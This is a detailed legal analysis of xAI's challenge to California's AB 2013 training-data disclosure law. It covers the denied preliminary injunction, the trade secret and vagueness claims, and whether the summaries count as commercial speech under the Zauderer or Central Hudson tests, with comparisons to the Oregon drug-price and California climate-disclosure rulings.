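Federal courts decide only real disputes, so a plaintiff must have standing. This means that the defendant's conduct has caused or threatens to cause the plaintiff a concrete injury that a court order could fix. AB 2013 had not taken effect when xAI sued, but a company can challenge a law before breaking it or being sued by the state if it faces a credible threat of enforcement.

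California argued that xAI lacked standing, but Judge Bernal disagreed. According to PPC Land, he reasoned that xAI had posted only its limited summary and plainly wanted to disclose no more, while the state would not rule out enforcing the law against it. Under Ninth Circuit precedent, such a refusal is enough to make the threat of enforcement credible.

The parties were still arguing about this promise in filings after the February hearing. xAI complained that the state, in its answer to the judge, had not met its obligation to say whether it planned any enforcement action, according to *XAI Presses Judge To Block California's AI Disclosure Law* (Weld, 2026).

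The state's reluctance to rule out suing over the December 30 summary therefore helped xAI. A promise not to sue might have ended the case, but it would also have signaled to every other developer that a similarly limited summary was enough. That may be why California made no such promise.

To establish standing, xAI only had to show that California might try to make it publish more than it wanted to. Its takings claim required it to show that the additional information would include a trade secret.

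### "Generalizations and hypotheticals"

Judge Bernal mainly criticized xAI for describing the AI industry instead of itself. He wrote that its "generalizations and hypotheticals" made it difficult to find that the company had met its "heavy burden", Bloomberg Law reported.

In its complaint, xAI acknowledged that "many AI companies will have overlap in the datasets they use" but argued that the differences matter competitively, according to a passage of the order quoted by PPC Land. It did not allege that its datasets were unique, that they were much larger or smaller than its competitors', or that it cleaned them in an unusual way. Any developer could have made the same argument, even one that trained only on data every other developer had.

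The motion has the same weakness. xAI wrote only that some developers "may use" less obvious sources of legal data, and that these "might have distinct data". It wrote that its own models will be better trained "so long as xAI uses datasets that its competitors do not". That claim is conditional, and the motion never gives an example of such a dataset.

xAI was much more specific about how it protects its information. Its employees sign confidentiality provisions, and they can reach only the datasets they need, for only as long as a project requires. The company stores the data in places that few people know about, sets up security alerts and stages simulated breaches. This is good evidence that xAI tries to keep the information confidential, but not that the information is valuable because rivals do not have it. A company can lock up a copy of Wikipedia.

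MLex (2026) reported that xAI's reply of February 9 referred to the "unique make-up of its datasets". That is at least a claim about xAI, but the phrase names a category of secret without describing what makes the mixture unusual.

The judge's demand for specifics was reasonable, at least for the takings claim, because xAI could have asked to file the details under seal. He wrote that it was "not lost on the Court" that datasets could be trade secrets, so xAI may still succeed on this claim if it identifies a specific trade secret. The law firm Jones Walker reads the ruling the same way.

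Judge Bernal made the same criticism of xAI's vagueness argument. xAI asked whether a developer must publish summaries for systems that it licenses from others or incorporates into its own products. In the passages printed by The Volokh Conspiracy, the judge replied that xAI had not alleged having any such systems, and that it "must actually face such a conundrum" before he could resolve it. He also noted that xAI had not alleged that the word "dataset" is ambiguous by the industry's own standards.

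The judge was less convincing when he added that xAI had clearly brought an as-applied challenge and not a facial one, since its motion had presented the vagueness claim as both. Unless xAI had dropped the facial challenge by the time of the ruling, he answered a narrower claim than the one it made. Problems that only other developers face are more relevant to a facial challenge, but considering them may not have changed the result, because courts are generally reluctant to let a plaintiff rely on how a law might confuse somebody else.

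### A possibility but not a likelihood

xAI came closest on the First Amendment. Judge Bernal wrote that it had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" but not a likelihood, because the information before him was insufficient.

A distinct possibility is less than a probability but much more than a token chance. The judge gave no number, but a 40 percent chance of xAI winning, for example, would fit both halves of his sentence. At those odds, he would have had to deny the motion, but California would still have had good reason to worry about the trial.

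He also explained how xAI might win. Evidence could show that high-level summaries are of little use for important consumer decisions, or that AB 2013 demands more than transparency requires. But the state might show that it has interests beyond transparency for its own sake. He left these questions open, writing that "It simply remains to be seen".

It is not obvious that xAI should lose because of this uncertainty. A party's likelihood of winning depends partly on who would have the burden of proof at trial, and Judge Bernal himself wrote that "the State must establish" that AB 2013 passes the Central Hudson test.

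The Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem in *Gonzales v. O Centro* (2006), in which a small religious group wanted to keep using a hallucinogenic tea in its ceremonies. The evidence about the tea's dangers was evenly balanced. The Court still upheld a preliminary injunction in the group's favor, because the government would have had to prove the danger at trial, and the side that has the burden of proof at trial also has it at the preliminary stage.

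By that reasoning, gaps in the evidence about AB 2013 should count against California. If nobody can yet tell whether the law demands more than necessary, the state has not yet shown that it doesn't. The judge could answer that courts applying Central Hudson let a state rely partly on common sense, and he thought it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could learn anything from a summary. But this supports only the claim that summaries have some use, not the claim that the state needed all twelve topics.

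This is probably the most vulnerable part of the ruling. xAI's opening brief on appeal made a related point, accusing the judge of speculation. The objection helps xAI less with its takings claim, because a plaintiff that says the government has taken its property has to prove that it owned the property.

### The "serious questions" rule

Courts in the Ninth Circuit can also grant an injunction to a plaintiff that cannot show a likelihood of success if it raises "serious questions" about the merits and the balance of hardships tips sharply in its favor. The requirements about irreparable harm and the public interest stay the same.

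The Supreme Court cast doubt on this approach in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), when it rejected the Ninth Circuit's practice of granting injunctions when irreparable harm was merely possible. The Ninth Circuit decided in *Alliance for the Wild Rockies v. Cottrell* (2011) that the "serious questions" rule had survived *Winter*. It had explained in an earlier case, over the assets of former Philippine president Ferdinand Marcos, that a serious question requires only a "fair chance" of success, not a probability.

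Judge Bernal described the speech claim as having a distinct possibility of winning, which sounds much like a fair chance. This suggests that xAI could have met the first part of the rule.

However, xAI did not invoke the rule in its motion. It wrote that it had to show "a substantial likelihood of success on the merits", which is if anything stricter than the usual Ninth Circuit standard and resembles the wording some other federal appeals courts use. The rule also does not appear in PPC Land's summary of the order or in the long passages that The Volokh Conspiracy printed, where the judge treats likelihood of success as the threshold.

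It is hard to say whether xAI would have won its motion under the rule. It could have argued that a secret is lost for good once published, while California would only have to wait longer for some web pages. The state had already given developers fifteen months to prepare, so another delay might not have seemed very serious.

The rule would have given xAI a better chance, but xAI probably still would have lost. The hardships have to tip sharply in its favor, and it would have run into the same lack of evidence. Because xAI had not identified a secret, the judge could not easily tell how much it stood to lose. xAI devoted less than two of its motion's 25 pages to harm and the public interest, and most of that discussion assumed that it had already shown a probable constitutional violation. The statewide injunction xAI wanted would also have burdened the state more than one limited to xAI.

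### What the denial changes

The ruling leaves California free for now to enforce AB 2013 against xAI and every other developer the law covers. The state's Department of Justice said it "celebrates this key win", according to Brittain. xAI can leave its limited summary as it is and risk an enforcement action, or publish more and give up whatever secrecy it has left. If the state sued, xAI could still argue in its defense that the law is unconstitutional.

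The denial does not settle whether AB 2013 is constitutional. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *University of Texas v. Camenisch* (1981), a judge's findings on a preliminary injunction do not bind the court at trial. Judge Bernal could later conclude that the summaries are not commercial speech, or that the law is too vague. He wrote that evidence might emerge that "eventually requires a different determination" on vagueness. His ruling also does not bind other judges, so another developer could bring its own challenge with more specific facts.

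xAI could also have stayed in the trial court and built a stronger case. As PPC Land notes, it could gather evidence through discovery, the process in which each side requests documents and testimony from the other, and then file a new motion or go on to summary judgment or trial. An engineer could name, under seal, a source that competitors lack. A survey could test whether customers understand the summaries, and experts could testify about what developers normally mean by "dataset" and "data point".

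xAI appealed instead, since federal law lets a party challenge the denial of a preliminary injunction without waiting for the case to end. The Ninth Circuit had not published a decision as of November 28, 2026, according to Popular AI. An appeals court normally considers only the evidence that the trial judge had, so xAI has to win there with the same record that Judge Bernal found too thin.

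## Is a training data summary commercial speech?

Judge Bernal had to answer this question before he could test the law against the First Amendment. AB 2013 dictates the subject of a public statement, so strict scrutiny was the default, as Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) explain in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*. California could avoid it only if the summaries are commercial speech. Under strict scrutiny, the law would probably be struck down, because the state could have collected the same facts from developers and published them itself.

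The judge concluded that the summaries are probably commercial speech, or more exactly, that xAI had not shown it was likely to prove otherwise. He relied heavily on a decision about drug prices that the Ninth Circuit had issued six months earlier.

### A definition that grew out of advertising

The Supreme Court usually describes commercial speech as speech that "does no more than propose a commercial transaction". A classified ad for a used car is the simplest example. Much of what businesses say is harder to classify, and in *Bolger v. Youngs Drug Products* (1983) the Court had to deal with a mixed case. A company wanted to mail people pamphlets that promoted its contraceptives but also discussed venereal disease and family planning, and a federal law restricted unsolicited advertisements for contraceptives. The Court held that the pamphlets were commercial speech, and pointed to three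 things that courts now call the Bolger factors:

- The company conceded that the pamphlets were advertisements.
- They referred to particular products.
- The company had an economic motive for mailing them.

No single factor is decisive, and speech can be commercial without meeting all three. But a training data summary meets only one, by referring to a particular product. It is not an advertisement, and xAI has an economic motive to withhold the information.

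xAI has made this last point on appeal, according to Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (LASST). The nonprofit replies that the argument "proves too much", since food companies have no economic motive to announce that their products contain saturated fat. This is a good reply. If a company wanted to publish a fact, the state would rarely need to require it, so almost every compulsory disclosure would fail a test that depends on the speaker's motive.

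xAI also wants courts to take the Supreme Court's short definition literally. In its March brief to that court, xAI wrote that the justices had "defined" commercial speech to cover only proposals for a transaction. LASST points out that the sentence xAI was quoting, from a 2001 case about mushroom growers, actually reads "usually defined".

xAI's better argument is that a company has to be speaking before a state can regulate its commercial speech. When a lawyer chooses to advertise, the state can make him add a line about court costs. AB 2013 applies even to a developer that never advertises at all. Many of the precedents for compulsory disclosure do concern advertisements, packaging or conversations with customers, so a free-standing web page is somewhat different. But a developer that offers a chatbot to the public is already in a market, and the Ninth Circuit has given more weight to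 that than to whether the company was advertising.

### Oregon's drug prices

The drug price case concerns a 2018 Oregon law. It applies to drugs that cost at least $100 for a month's supply and whose price rose by at least 10 percent in a year. Their makers must report their sales, profits and costs, and the factors behind the increase, to a state agency. The agency posts the reports online, but leaves out trade secrets unless the public interest requires their disclosure. PhRMA, the drug industry's trade association, sued. A federal judge in Oregon agreed that the reports were commercial speech but struck down the reporting requirement.

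The Ninth Circuit reversed him in August 2025, by two votes to one on the speech claim. Judge Lucy Koh wrote in *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025) that the Bolger factors were "inapt" for mandatory reports because the Supreme Court had designed them for voluntary speech. She imagined that Oregon had instead made drug companies announce their price increases in television commercials. Those announcements would probably count as commercial speech under the traditional tests, even though they would burden the companies more than a yearly report does. She thought it would be strange to review the lighter requirement more strictly.

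Koh instead considered whether the speech gave people information about an "actual or potential" transaction. The Ninth Circuit had already applied commercial speech law to similar rules. One required San Francisco landlords to give tenants contact details for tenants' rights groups before negotiating a buyout, and another required Berkeley phone shops to tell customers about federal guidelines on radiation. Both disclosures help someone decide whether to agree to a deal, even though neither proposes a sale.

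Judge Bernal adopted this reasoning and quoted it at length. In the passages that The Volokh Conspiracy printed, he wrote that AB 2013 helps people decide whether to use xAI's model "relative to the other options on the market". xAI told the Supreme Court that he "felt bound" by the Oregon decision. He probably did, and rightly, because federal trial judges in California have to follow the Ninth Circuit.

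On appeal, xAI argues that the two laws differ because Oregon's drug companies report to an agency, while AB 2013 makes developers address the public directly. Koh thought this difference could matter. She would have preferred to apply strict scrutiny to reports to the government only when they demand a political or ideological statement. Two other federal appeals courts already take a similar approach. She described the law on direct statements to the public as "fairly well-settled", with strict scrutiny as the starting point unless the speech is commercial. California might therefore have had an easier case if it had required developers to file their summaries with a state office.

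However, Koh's decision did not depend on that preference, because she assumed that strict scrutiny was the default for Oregon's reports too and still held that they were commercial speech. This reasoning applies equally to AB 2013. The landlords and phone shops in her examples also spoke directly to private individuals. xAI's distinction therefore shows why California needs the commercial speech category, but gives little reason to exclude the summaries from it.

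A more useful difference for xAI is the subject of the disclosures. The source of a dataset, unlike a price, is not a term of sale. Koh described Oregon's reports as "product-specific economic information", and a list of datasets is product-specific but not especially economic. But buyers care about more than price, and courts have also treated country-of-origin labels on meat and health warnings on advertisements for sugary drinks as commercial speech.

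### Hate speech and harm to children

Two other California laws required companies to submit reports to the state, and in 2024 the Ninth Circuit refused to treat those reports as commercial speech. Submitting disclosures to an agency therefore does not guarantee that courts will review them leniently.

Musk's social media company brought one of the cases, *X Corp. v. Bonta*, over AB 587, which required large platforms to report whether and how they defined hate speech or racism, extremism, disinformation, harassment and foreign political interference, and how they dealt with such content. The law professor Eric Goldman counted at least 161 separate disclosures in the original law in his blog post *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California's Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)*.

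The appeals court blocked these reports, mainly because a platform would have to restate its policies in the state's terms and so reveal its opinions on "intensely debated and politically fraught topics". For instance, it might have to reveal whether it regarded posts about election fraud as misinformation. The court accepted that a platform's existing terms of service and moderation policies may be commercial speech, but it treated a company's "opinions about and reasons for" those policies as different in kind.

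The other case, *NetChoice v. Bonta*, concerned California's Age-Appropriate Design Code. The law required online businesses to assess whether each service that children were likely to use could harm them, and to report on the risks. The Ninth Circuit held that this requirement made companies "opine on potential harm to children" and turned them into censors for the state. The court applied strict scrutiny even though the reports were confidential.

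To reconcile the Oregon decision with both rulings, Koh reasoned that the two California laws had required subjective opinions on political questions, while Oregon's required facts about a product. That description fits sales figures more easily than the reasons for a price increase, since Oregon's regulations call for a narrative of "all major financial and nonfinancial factors". Koh answered that a company can report what it considered when it set a price without giving an opinion. Oregon's lawyer had also told the court that a short list would be enough, such as "supply cost increases, research costs, and investor return".

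### Where training data falls

Training data is closer to Oregon's drug prices. A developer can answer most of the twelve topics from its own records, such as when it collected the data or whether it paid for it. It does not have to define hate speech or predict who might suffer harm, and it can write the summary in its own words. Judge Bernal gave the example of a consumer who wants to know whether a developer used certain medical data, and he saw nothing political in that question.

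Two topics are less straightforward, and xAI has singled them out on appeal. A developer must describe how its datasets further the system's intended purpose, and must give the intended purpose of any cleaning. LASST says there is no controversy about why developers clean data. That is true when they are deleting duplicate phone numbers. But suppose a developer removes posts that it considers racist, or articles from news outlets that it considers unreliable. An honest explanation would involve the kind of judgment that the court protected in *X Corp.*

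California can answer, as Koh did, that a company's past reasons are historical facts. The developer could also write that it removed hateful material without saying what it counts as hateful. The Oregon regulations required a fuller explanation than this, and the Ninth Circuit upheld that requirement. So the objection probably fails under current law. If it succeeded, a court might be able to block only those two requirements.

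xAI would do much better under the approach of Judge Carlos Bea, who dissented on the speech claim in the Oregon case. He accepted that drug companies could have to report ordinary marketing facts, such as list prices and how long a drug had been on sale. He objected to making them explain their pricing strategy. According to Koh, he would limit commercial speech to the sort of thing people would disclose anyway when proposing a deal. AI developers seldom volunteer the sources of their data to customers, so several of the twelve topics might fail his test.

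Bea also complained that the majority's approach had no limiting principle. xAI makes the same point in its Supreme Court brief, imagining a state that requires a car manufacturer to disclose whether it thinks a competitor's SUV is better than its own, or a clothing brand to disclose how much it spends on electricity. The first example is not very worrying, because the state would be demanding an opinion, and the two 2024 rulings give the manufacturer a good argument against that.

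The electricity bill is a harder case because it is a plain fact, some customers care about it, and Koh's reasoning might well cover it. She stressed that Oregon's reports were closely connected to sales of particular drugs, but "close" leaves a lot of room for argument. xAI is right that the category of commercial speech has become broad, but a state whose law falls within it must still defend that law under one of the two commercial speech tests.

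Sokhansanj and Arnold see a different pattern in the cases, though they do not present it as a formal rule. Judges seem more suspicious of disclosures that suggest a product is harmful than of those that simply explain how it works. The disclosures AB 2013 requires are fairly close to the second kind. A developer may be embarrassed to disclose that it used copyrighted books, but the law does not require it to say that using them was wrong.

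### The Oregon case at the Supreme Court

The Oregon decision still binds judges in the Ninth Circuit, but the Supreme Court may review it. The Ninth Circuit declined to rehear the case in October 2025, and PhRMA petitioned the Supreme Court on February 20, 2026, according to the Court's docket, *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America, Petitioner v. Sean O'Day* (2026). The case name changed because the defendant is whoever runs the Oregon agency.

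Oregon at first chose not to respond to the petition, but on March 30, four days after xAI filed its brief, the Court asked the state for a response. On June 22 the Court asked for the federal government's view on whether to hear the case, as Moreno (2026) reported in *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law*.

The Court makes only about a dozen such requests a term, out of thousands of petitions, according to Morgan (2026), in *Justices' "CVSG" Signals Interest in Drug Companies' Challenge to Oregon Compelled Speech*. Morgan, a lawyer at the Washington Legal Foundation, hopes the justices will reverse the decision, but the request does suggest that at least some of them are interested in the case. The petition was still pending in September 2026, according to Georgetown Law's litigation tracker, *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi*.

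LASST's brief mentions a pending application to stay (suspend) the Oregon decision. This appears to be a mistake, because the docket number in the brief belongs to a request for more time to file the petition, which Justice Elena Kagan had granted in January.

LASST argues that California does not need the Oregon decision because the Ninth Circuit's earlier rulings on cell phones and sugary drinks also support the state. This argument would help California if the Supreme Court reversed the Oregon decision on narrow grounds. PhRMA's first question, as printed on SCOTUSblog's *PhRMA v. O'Day* (2026), is about a "government reporting requirement", so the justices could decide the case without saying much about statements to the public. But if they adopted xAI's definition, which limits commercial speech to proposals for a transaction, the earlier rulings would be in doubt too, and AB 2013 would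 probably face strict scrutiny.

### The claim of viewpoint discrimination

xAI has a second argument for strict scrutiny, which is that AB 2013 discriminates by viewpoint. A law does this when it favors one side of a debate over another, and courts are especially hostile to it. If xAI is right, it may not matter whether the summaries are commercial speech. The company has kept this argument on appeal, according to Transformer.

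xAI also argued in its motion that the law's three exemptions are "proxies for viewpoint discrimination" because they cover military models but not, for example, creative-writing models. This argument is weak because the exemptions depend on what a system does and, for defense systems, on who can use it. The developer's politics don't affect whether a system is exempt.

The other part concerns bias, where xAI has a stronger argument. It argues that a model's answers depend on its data, so a state that exposes the data to reduce bias is indirectly trying to change what the model says. Goldman made a related criticism of AB 587. He thought the court in *X Corp.* should have worried less about whether the reports were commercial and more about how they would push platforms to change their editorial standards. Public criticism could affect a developer's choice of training data as well as an editor's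 choice of what to publish, though the two choices are not quite the same.

As evidence of the state's aim, xAI cites two phrases from the Senate floor analysis of August 20, 2024, a document that describes a bill for senators before they vote. Page 7 refers to data "riddled with implicit and explicit biases", and page 3 says that transparency about training data will help "identify and mitigate biases". The motion presents the page 3 phrase as part of the analysis's description of the bill's purpose.

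Judge Bernal's first answer was that the "riddled with" language came from the California Labor Federation. That answers the point about page 7, because analyses of this kind often summarize supporters' arguments, and a lobbying group cannot speak for the legislature. But it does not address page 3, and the Senate Judiciary Committee had seen the same benefit in the bill.

His second answer is more useful because it applies to both phrases. He wrote that nothing in the statute suggests an attempt to influence what xAI's models say or a plan to censor models because of their data. Developers do not have to assess their data for bias or remove anything. xAI acknowledges in its own motion that AB 2013 has no statement of purpose.

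xAI relies on *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted drug companies' use of doctors' prescribing records for marketing. That law's formal legislative findings showed that Vermont wanted to make the companies' marketing less effective. Two phrases in a staff analysis are much weaker evidence of a legislature's purpose.

A state can help people identify bias by giving them information, but to "mitigate" bias, someone has to act on that information. Customers might abandon a model because its sources look slanted, and the developer might change the sources in response. The judge accepted that some people would choose models this way and said they were entitled to. The pressure would come from customers, who disagree about politics, and the state would not be telling anyone which slant to avoid.

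xAI would have a stronger claim if the attorney general began rejecting summaries because he disliked the datasets in them. It would also have one if California made developers judge how biased their data is, which Sokhansanj and Arnold consider harder to defend than a requirement to disclose its sources.

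## Which free speech test applies, and does the law pass it?

A court that treats the summaries as commercial speech must choose between two tests. California must justify what it demands from developers under Central Hudson, while courts usually uphold plain factual disclosures under Zauderer. Judge Bernal chose Central Hudson, the harder test for the state, and still did not think xAI was likely to win. But a 2019 Ninth Circuit decision suggests that Zauderer applies, and if the appeals court follows it, xAI's free speech claim becomes much weaker.

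### How the two tests fit together

The Supreme Court created the tests five years apart, the first for a ban on advertising and the second for a required disclosure. In *Central Hudson*, New York had barred a utility from promoting electricity use, and the Court asked whether the state had a good enough reason for the ban. *Zauderer* concerned a lawyer's newspaper advertisement that offered to represent women injured by the Dalkon Shield contraceptive device and included a drawing of it. The Court held that Ohio could not punish him for the offer or the drawing, but could require him to mention court costs. It reasoned that a ban keeps information from consumers, while a required disclosure gives them more.

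However, the Court also described Ohio's aim as preventing deception, since many people do not know that legal costs and legal fees are different things. It has never clearly decided whether the lenient test depends on that aim. Sokhansanj and Arnold describe three views:

- Zauderer governs laws that compel commercial speech, and Central Hudson governs laws that restrict it. The state does not have to be fighting deception, as long as the disclosure is factual and uncontroversial. Courts have applied Zauderer in this way to cigarette warnings, origin labels on meat and a federal rule that made companies explain why they were buying back their own shares.
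- Central Hudson is the general test, and Zauderer is an exception to it. If a disclosure does not qualify for the exception, the state can still try to defend it under Central Hudson.
- Zauderer applies only when the state is correcting something misleading.

A judge who held either of the broader views would probably apply Zauderer to AB 2013 if the summaries are factual and uncontroversial. A judge who limited the test to cases of deception would not, because AB 2013 applies whether or not a developer has misled anyone. Sokhansanj and Arnold call that limit a minority position.

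### Why Judge Bernal chose Central Hudson

Judge Bernal came close to choosing the lenient Zauderer test. In the passages that The Volokh Conspiracy printed, he wrote that he "might be inclined" to find the required speech factual, noncontroversial and not unduly burdensome, which would satisfy most of the test. But he thought the Supreme Court had made only "limited use" of Zauderer outside misleading advertising, and that AB 2013 was "even further afield" from the setting in which the test arose.

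Judge Bernal relied on *Milavetz* (2010), in which the Supreme Court applied Zauderer to a federal law that made debt relief firms state in their advertisements that they help people file for bankruptcy. The Court also mentioned an earlier case, *In re R.M.J.* (1982), in which it had used Central Hudson because the advertisements were not inherently misleading. Judge Bernal thought this favored Central Hudson for AB 2013. But the Court struck down limits in *R.M.J.* on the words that Missouri lawyers could use to describe their work, so the case is weak evidence about a law that makes a business add a fact.

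A more serious problem is *CTIA v. Berkeley* (2019), which binds federal trial judges in California. Berkeley required phone shops to tell customers that carrying a phone in a pocket could expose them to more radiation than federal guidelines allow. Although the city did not accuse the shops of deceiving anyone, the Ninth Circuit applied Zauderer and held that interests other than preventing deception can support a required disclosure. The court had held the same in 2017, and it reached the same result after the Supreme Court told it to reconsider in light of a decision about pregnancy centers.

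Judge Bernal does not mention *CTIA* in the published passages, and he probably held California to a stricter test than he needed to. xAI could answer that phone radiation is a health matter and training data mostly is not, but the Ninth Circuit's reasoning was not limited to health.

The state's supporters want the appeals court to apply a different test. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (LASST) argues that Zauderer is the right test and that AB 2013 passes it. The Knight Institute similarly asks for a "relaxed standard of review" for laws that help accurate product information circulate. California won in the trial court, so it can defend that result on grounds the judge rejected.

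The judge also wrote in the order that "Plaintiff contends that Zauderer" provides the appropriate standard, which is puzzling because the plaintiff is xAI and Zauderer is the test most favorable to the state. In its motion, xAI asks for strict scrutiny, then argues that the law fails "whatever form of heightened scrutiny applies". The motion's list of authorities includes neither Zauderer nor Central Hudson.

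The judge may have written "Plaintiff" where he meant "Defendant", since a state defending a disclosure law would want the more lenient test. Or xAI may have argued in its February reply that the law fails even under Zauderer, and the judge may have taken this as a request for that test. The motion alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right. The sentence did not affect the outcome, but it may explain why some coverage called Zauderer the stricter test, since readers would expect a company challenging the law to ask for the test that is harder to pass.

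### When a true statement is still controversial

Zauderer does not cover every true statement. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), which the Ninth Circuit had to take into account in *CTIA*, the Supreme Court considered a California law that applied to crisis pregnancy centers, which generally oppose abortion. The law required licensed centers to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion, with a phone number to call. Although the notice was accurate, the Court refused to apply Zauderer because the notice was not about the centers' own services and because abortion is "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic".

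Unlicensed centers had to state in their advertisements, in as many as 13 languages, that they had no license. The Court also struck down that requirement. It did not decide whether Zauderer applied, because the requirement would have failed even that test. California had shown only a hypothetical problem, and the notice could drown out a center's own message.

AB 2013 avoids most of these difficulties. A developer describes its own product in its own words, and a page on its website leaves room for anything else it wants to say. The Court in *NIFLA* also wrote that it was not questioning "purely factual and uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products".

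xAI could point out that training AI on copyrighted books is itself the subject of bitter lawsuits. But in *CTIA* the Ninth Circuit asked whether Berkeley had made shops "take sides in a heated political controversy". A developer can disclose that it used books without taking a position on whether it was allowed to.

*NIFLA* helps xAI in one respect. The Supreme Court required California to prove that the notice in that case was neither unjustified nor unduly burdensome, so even under *Zauderer* the state needs to identify a real problem.

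A disclosure can also be controversial because experts disagree about whether it is true. In *National Association of Wheat Growers v. Bonta* (2023), the Ninth Circuit considered a cancer warning that California wanted to require for glyphosate, a common weedkiller. A World Health Organization agency had classified glyphosate as probably carcinogenic, but the US Environmental Protection Agency and other regulators disagreed. The court held that the warning did not qualify for Zauderer, which it treated in effect as an exception to Central Hudson. The warning also failed Central Hudson, partly because California could have publicized its own view of glyphosate without making the manufacturers do it.

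Neither objection carries over easily to AB 2013. Scientists may disagree about how training data affects a model, but the developer knows which data it used. California cannot publish that information itself because it does not have it. The state could collect the facts from developers privately and post them. That would spare xAI from speaking to the public, but its competitors would learn just as much.

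### Applying Central Hudson

Central Hudson requires a substantial state interest, and California's interest is in informing people who are choosing between AI models. xAI dismisses this as curiosity, and Judge Bernal agreed that "consumer curiosity" alone is generally not enough.

The best-known case on whether consumer curiosity can justify a disclosure law is *International Dairy Foods v. Amestoy* (1996), in which a federal appeals court in New York blocked a Vermont law requiring labels on milk from hormone-treated cows. Federal regulators had found no significant difference in the milk, and Vermont relied on the public's wish to know rather than on any claim about health. Training data is different because it changes the product, as xAI itself insists, so customers may have a practical use for the information and not just be curious about it.

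The judge left open whether the state's interests go beyond "transparency for its own sake", so California should probably be careful how it describes them. On appeal, it has argued that AB 2013 advances "an important governmental interest" in providing transparency to the public, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. That sounds close to transparency for its own sake. The state's other description of its interest, that the summaries help consumers decide which model to use, is safer.

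The law must also directly advance the interest. If the aim is to inform customers, a disclosure does this almost by definition, as long as some customers can use the information. Judge Bernal found it hard to believe that none could. Other aims would need more proof. To rely on reducing bias, for example, California would have to show that publishing the summaries changes what customers or developers do.

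Exemptions can weaken a law at this stage. In *Rubin v. Coors* (1995), the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on printing alcohol content on beer labels, partly because the government allowed the same information on spirits. AB 2013 has three exemptions, but they do little to undermine its purpose of informing consumers. One covers aircraft software, for example, which few people choosing a chatbot would also be buying.

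Judge Bernal did not decide whether AB 2013 demands more than necessary. xAI argued in its motion that test reports would help consumers more than "an exhaustive list of the raw datasets". But AB 2013 requires a high-level summary, not an exhaustive list. Even if test reports were more useful, they would not necessarily be less burdensome, and requiring them would also compel speech.

xAI could make a better argument by proposing a narrower version of the same law. The legislature could have limited the duty to models that people still use, or let developers withhold trade secrets. Oregon usually keeps trade secrets out of the drug price reports that it posts. An exception like that would preserve most of what customers learn. California can reply that it needs only a reasonable fit, and that developers would be tempted to call every unusual source a secret.

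The state has the burden of proof under Central Hudson, so leaving this question open should have hurt California more than xAI. In Ninth Circuit speech cases, a challenger seeking a preliminary injunction needs only a "colorable claim" that the law infringes its rights, and the government must then justify the law. Judge Otis Wright quoted this rule in the Central District of California's *Order Denying Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025), in a dispute over climate disclosures. The rule comes from a 2022 case about cancer warnings for acrylamide, a chemical in some cooked foods, so it covers compelled commercial speech.

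A claim with a "distinct possibility" of winning is surely colorable, so California's safest argument on appeal may be that Judge Bernal should have applied the easier test.

### The climate disclosure ruling

On November 9, 2026, nine days before it heard xAI's appeal, the Ninth Circuit reviewed Judge Wright's refusal to block two California laws that the US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups were challenging. SB 253 requires companies that do business in the state and have more than $1 billion in annual revenue to report their greenhouse gas emissions. SB 261 requires companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report their financial risks from climate change.

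Judge Jacqueline Nguyen wrote for a divided panel of three. According to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026), the panel treated the parts of the laws differently:

| Required disclosure | Test | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Scope 1 and 2: emissions from a company's own sources and from the energy it buys | Intermediate scrutiny | Probably constitutional, so the state may enforce it |
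| Scope 3: emissions from suppliers, customers and other outside sources | Strict scrutiny | Probably unconstitutional |
| SB 261: climate-related financial risks | Strict scrutiny | Probably unconstitutional |

The Scope 1 and 2 figures were commercial speech because they were facts about a company's own operations and mattered to investors. Nguyen compared them to "product warnings in capital markets". Companies can report them without accepting blame for their emissions or endorsing the state's climate policy.

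The panel found that California has substantial interests in giving investors information that companies already have and in reducing emissions. It rejected a third interest, preventing misleading speech, because the record did not show that companies routinely mislead people when they talk about climate change, according to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026).

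The panel rejected the business groups' argument that the state could have estimated emissions itself or limited the duty to public companies. It also credited studies in which mandatory Scope 1 and 2 reporting cut emissions by about 7 to 8 percent.

Scope 3 was different because the information belongs to other businesses. A company would have to collect it from its suppliers or rely on industry averages, and Morrison Foerster reports that the panel considered neither accurate enough to justify the requirement. SB 261's disclosures would be even less purely factual, because companies would have to predict future legislation, lawsuits and damage to their reputations, and judge how climate change should affect their plans.

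The climate disclosure ruling mostly helps AB 2013, although *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws* (Stempel, 2026) described it as a setback for the state. Disclosing training data resembles disclosing Scope 1 emissions, since a developer reports its own actions. If the state has a substantial interest in telling investors what companies know about their emissions, it is hard to see why its interest in telling customers what developers know about their models would be trivial.

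The panel's tailoring analysis also helps California. The panel did not require the state to estimate a factory's emissions itself, even though the state could at least attempt to. The state has much less chance of estimating what data a developer used to train a model.

The comparison helps California less on evidence. In the climate case, the state had the emissions studies and testimony from the state pension fund CalPERS that it values the information when it invests. Judge Bernal cites no comparable witness in the published passages of his order. But the climate challengers also had better evidence of cost than xAI does. U-Haul's chairman estimated that complying with both climate laws would cost at least $3 million a year, while xAI gave no figure.

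The Scope 3 ruling could matter to companies that substantially modify a model another company trained, because AB 2013 covers them too. If the law makes them describe data they never saw, they could argue that they are like a manufacturer reporting its suppliers' emissions. This argument is of little use to xAI, which trains its own models.

The panel did not decide whether Zauderer applied to SB 253. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Opening Brief* had argued that it did not, but the panel did not need to settle the question because Scope 1 and 2 reporting passed Central Hudson, the harder test. The judges in xAI's case could also avoid the question if they think AB 2013 passes Central Hudson. If they think it fails, they will have to decide whether Zauderer saves the law.

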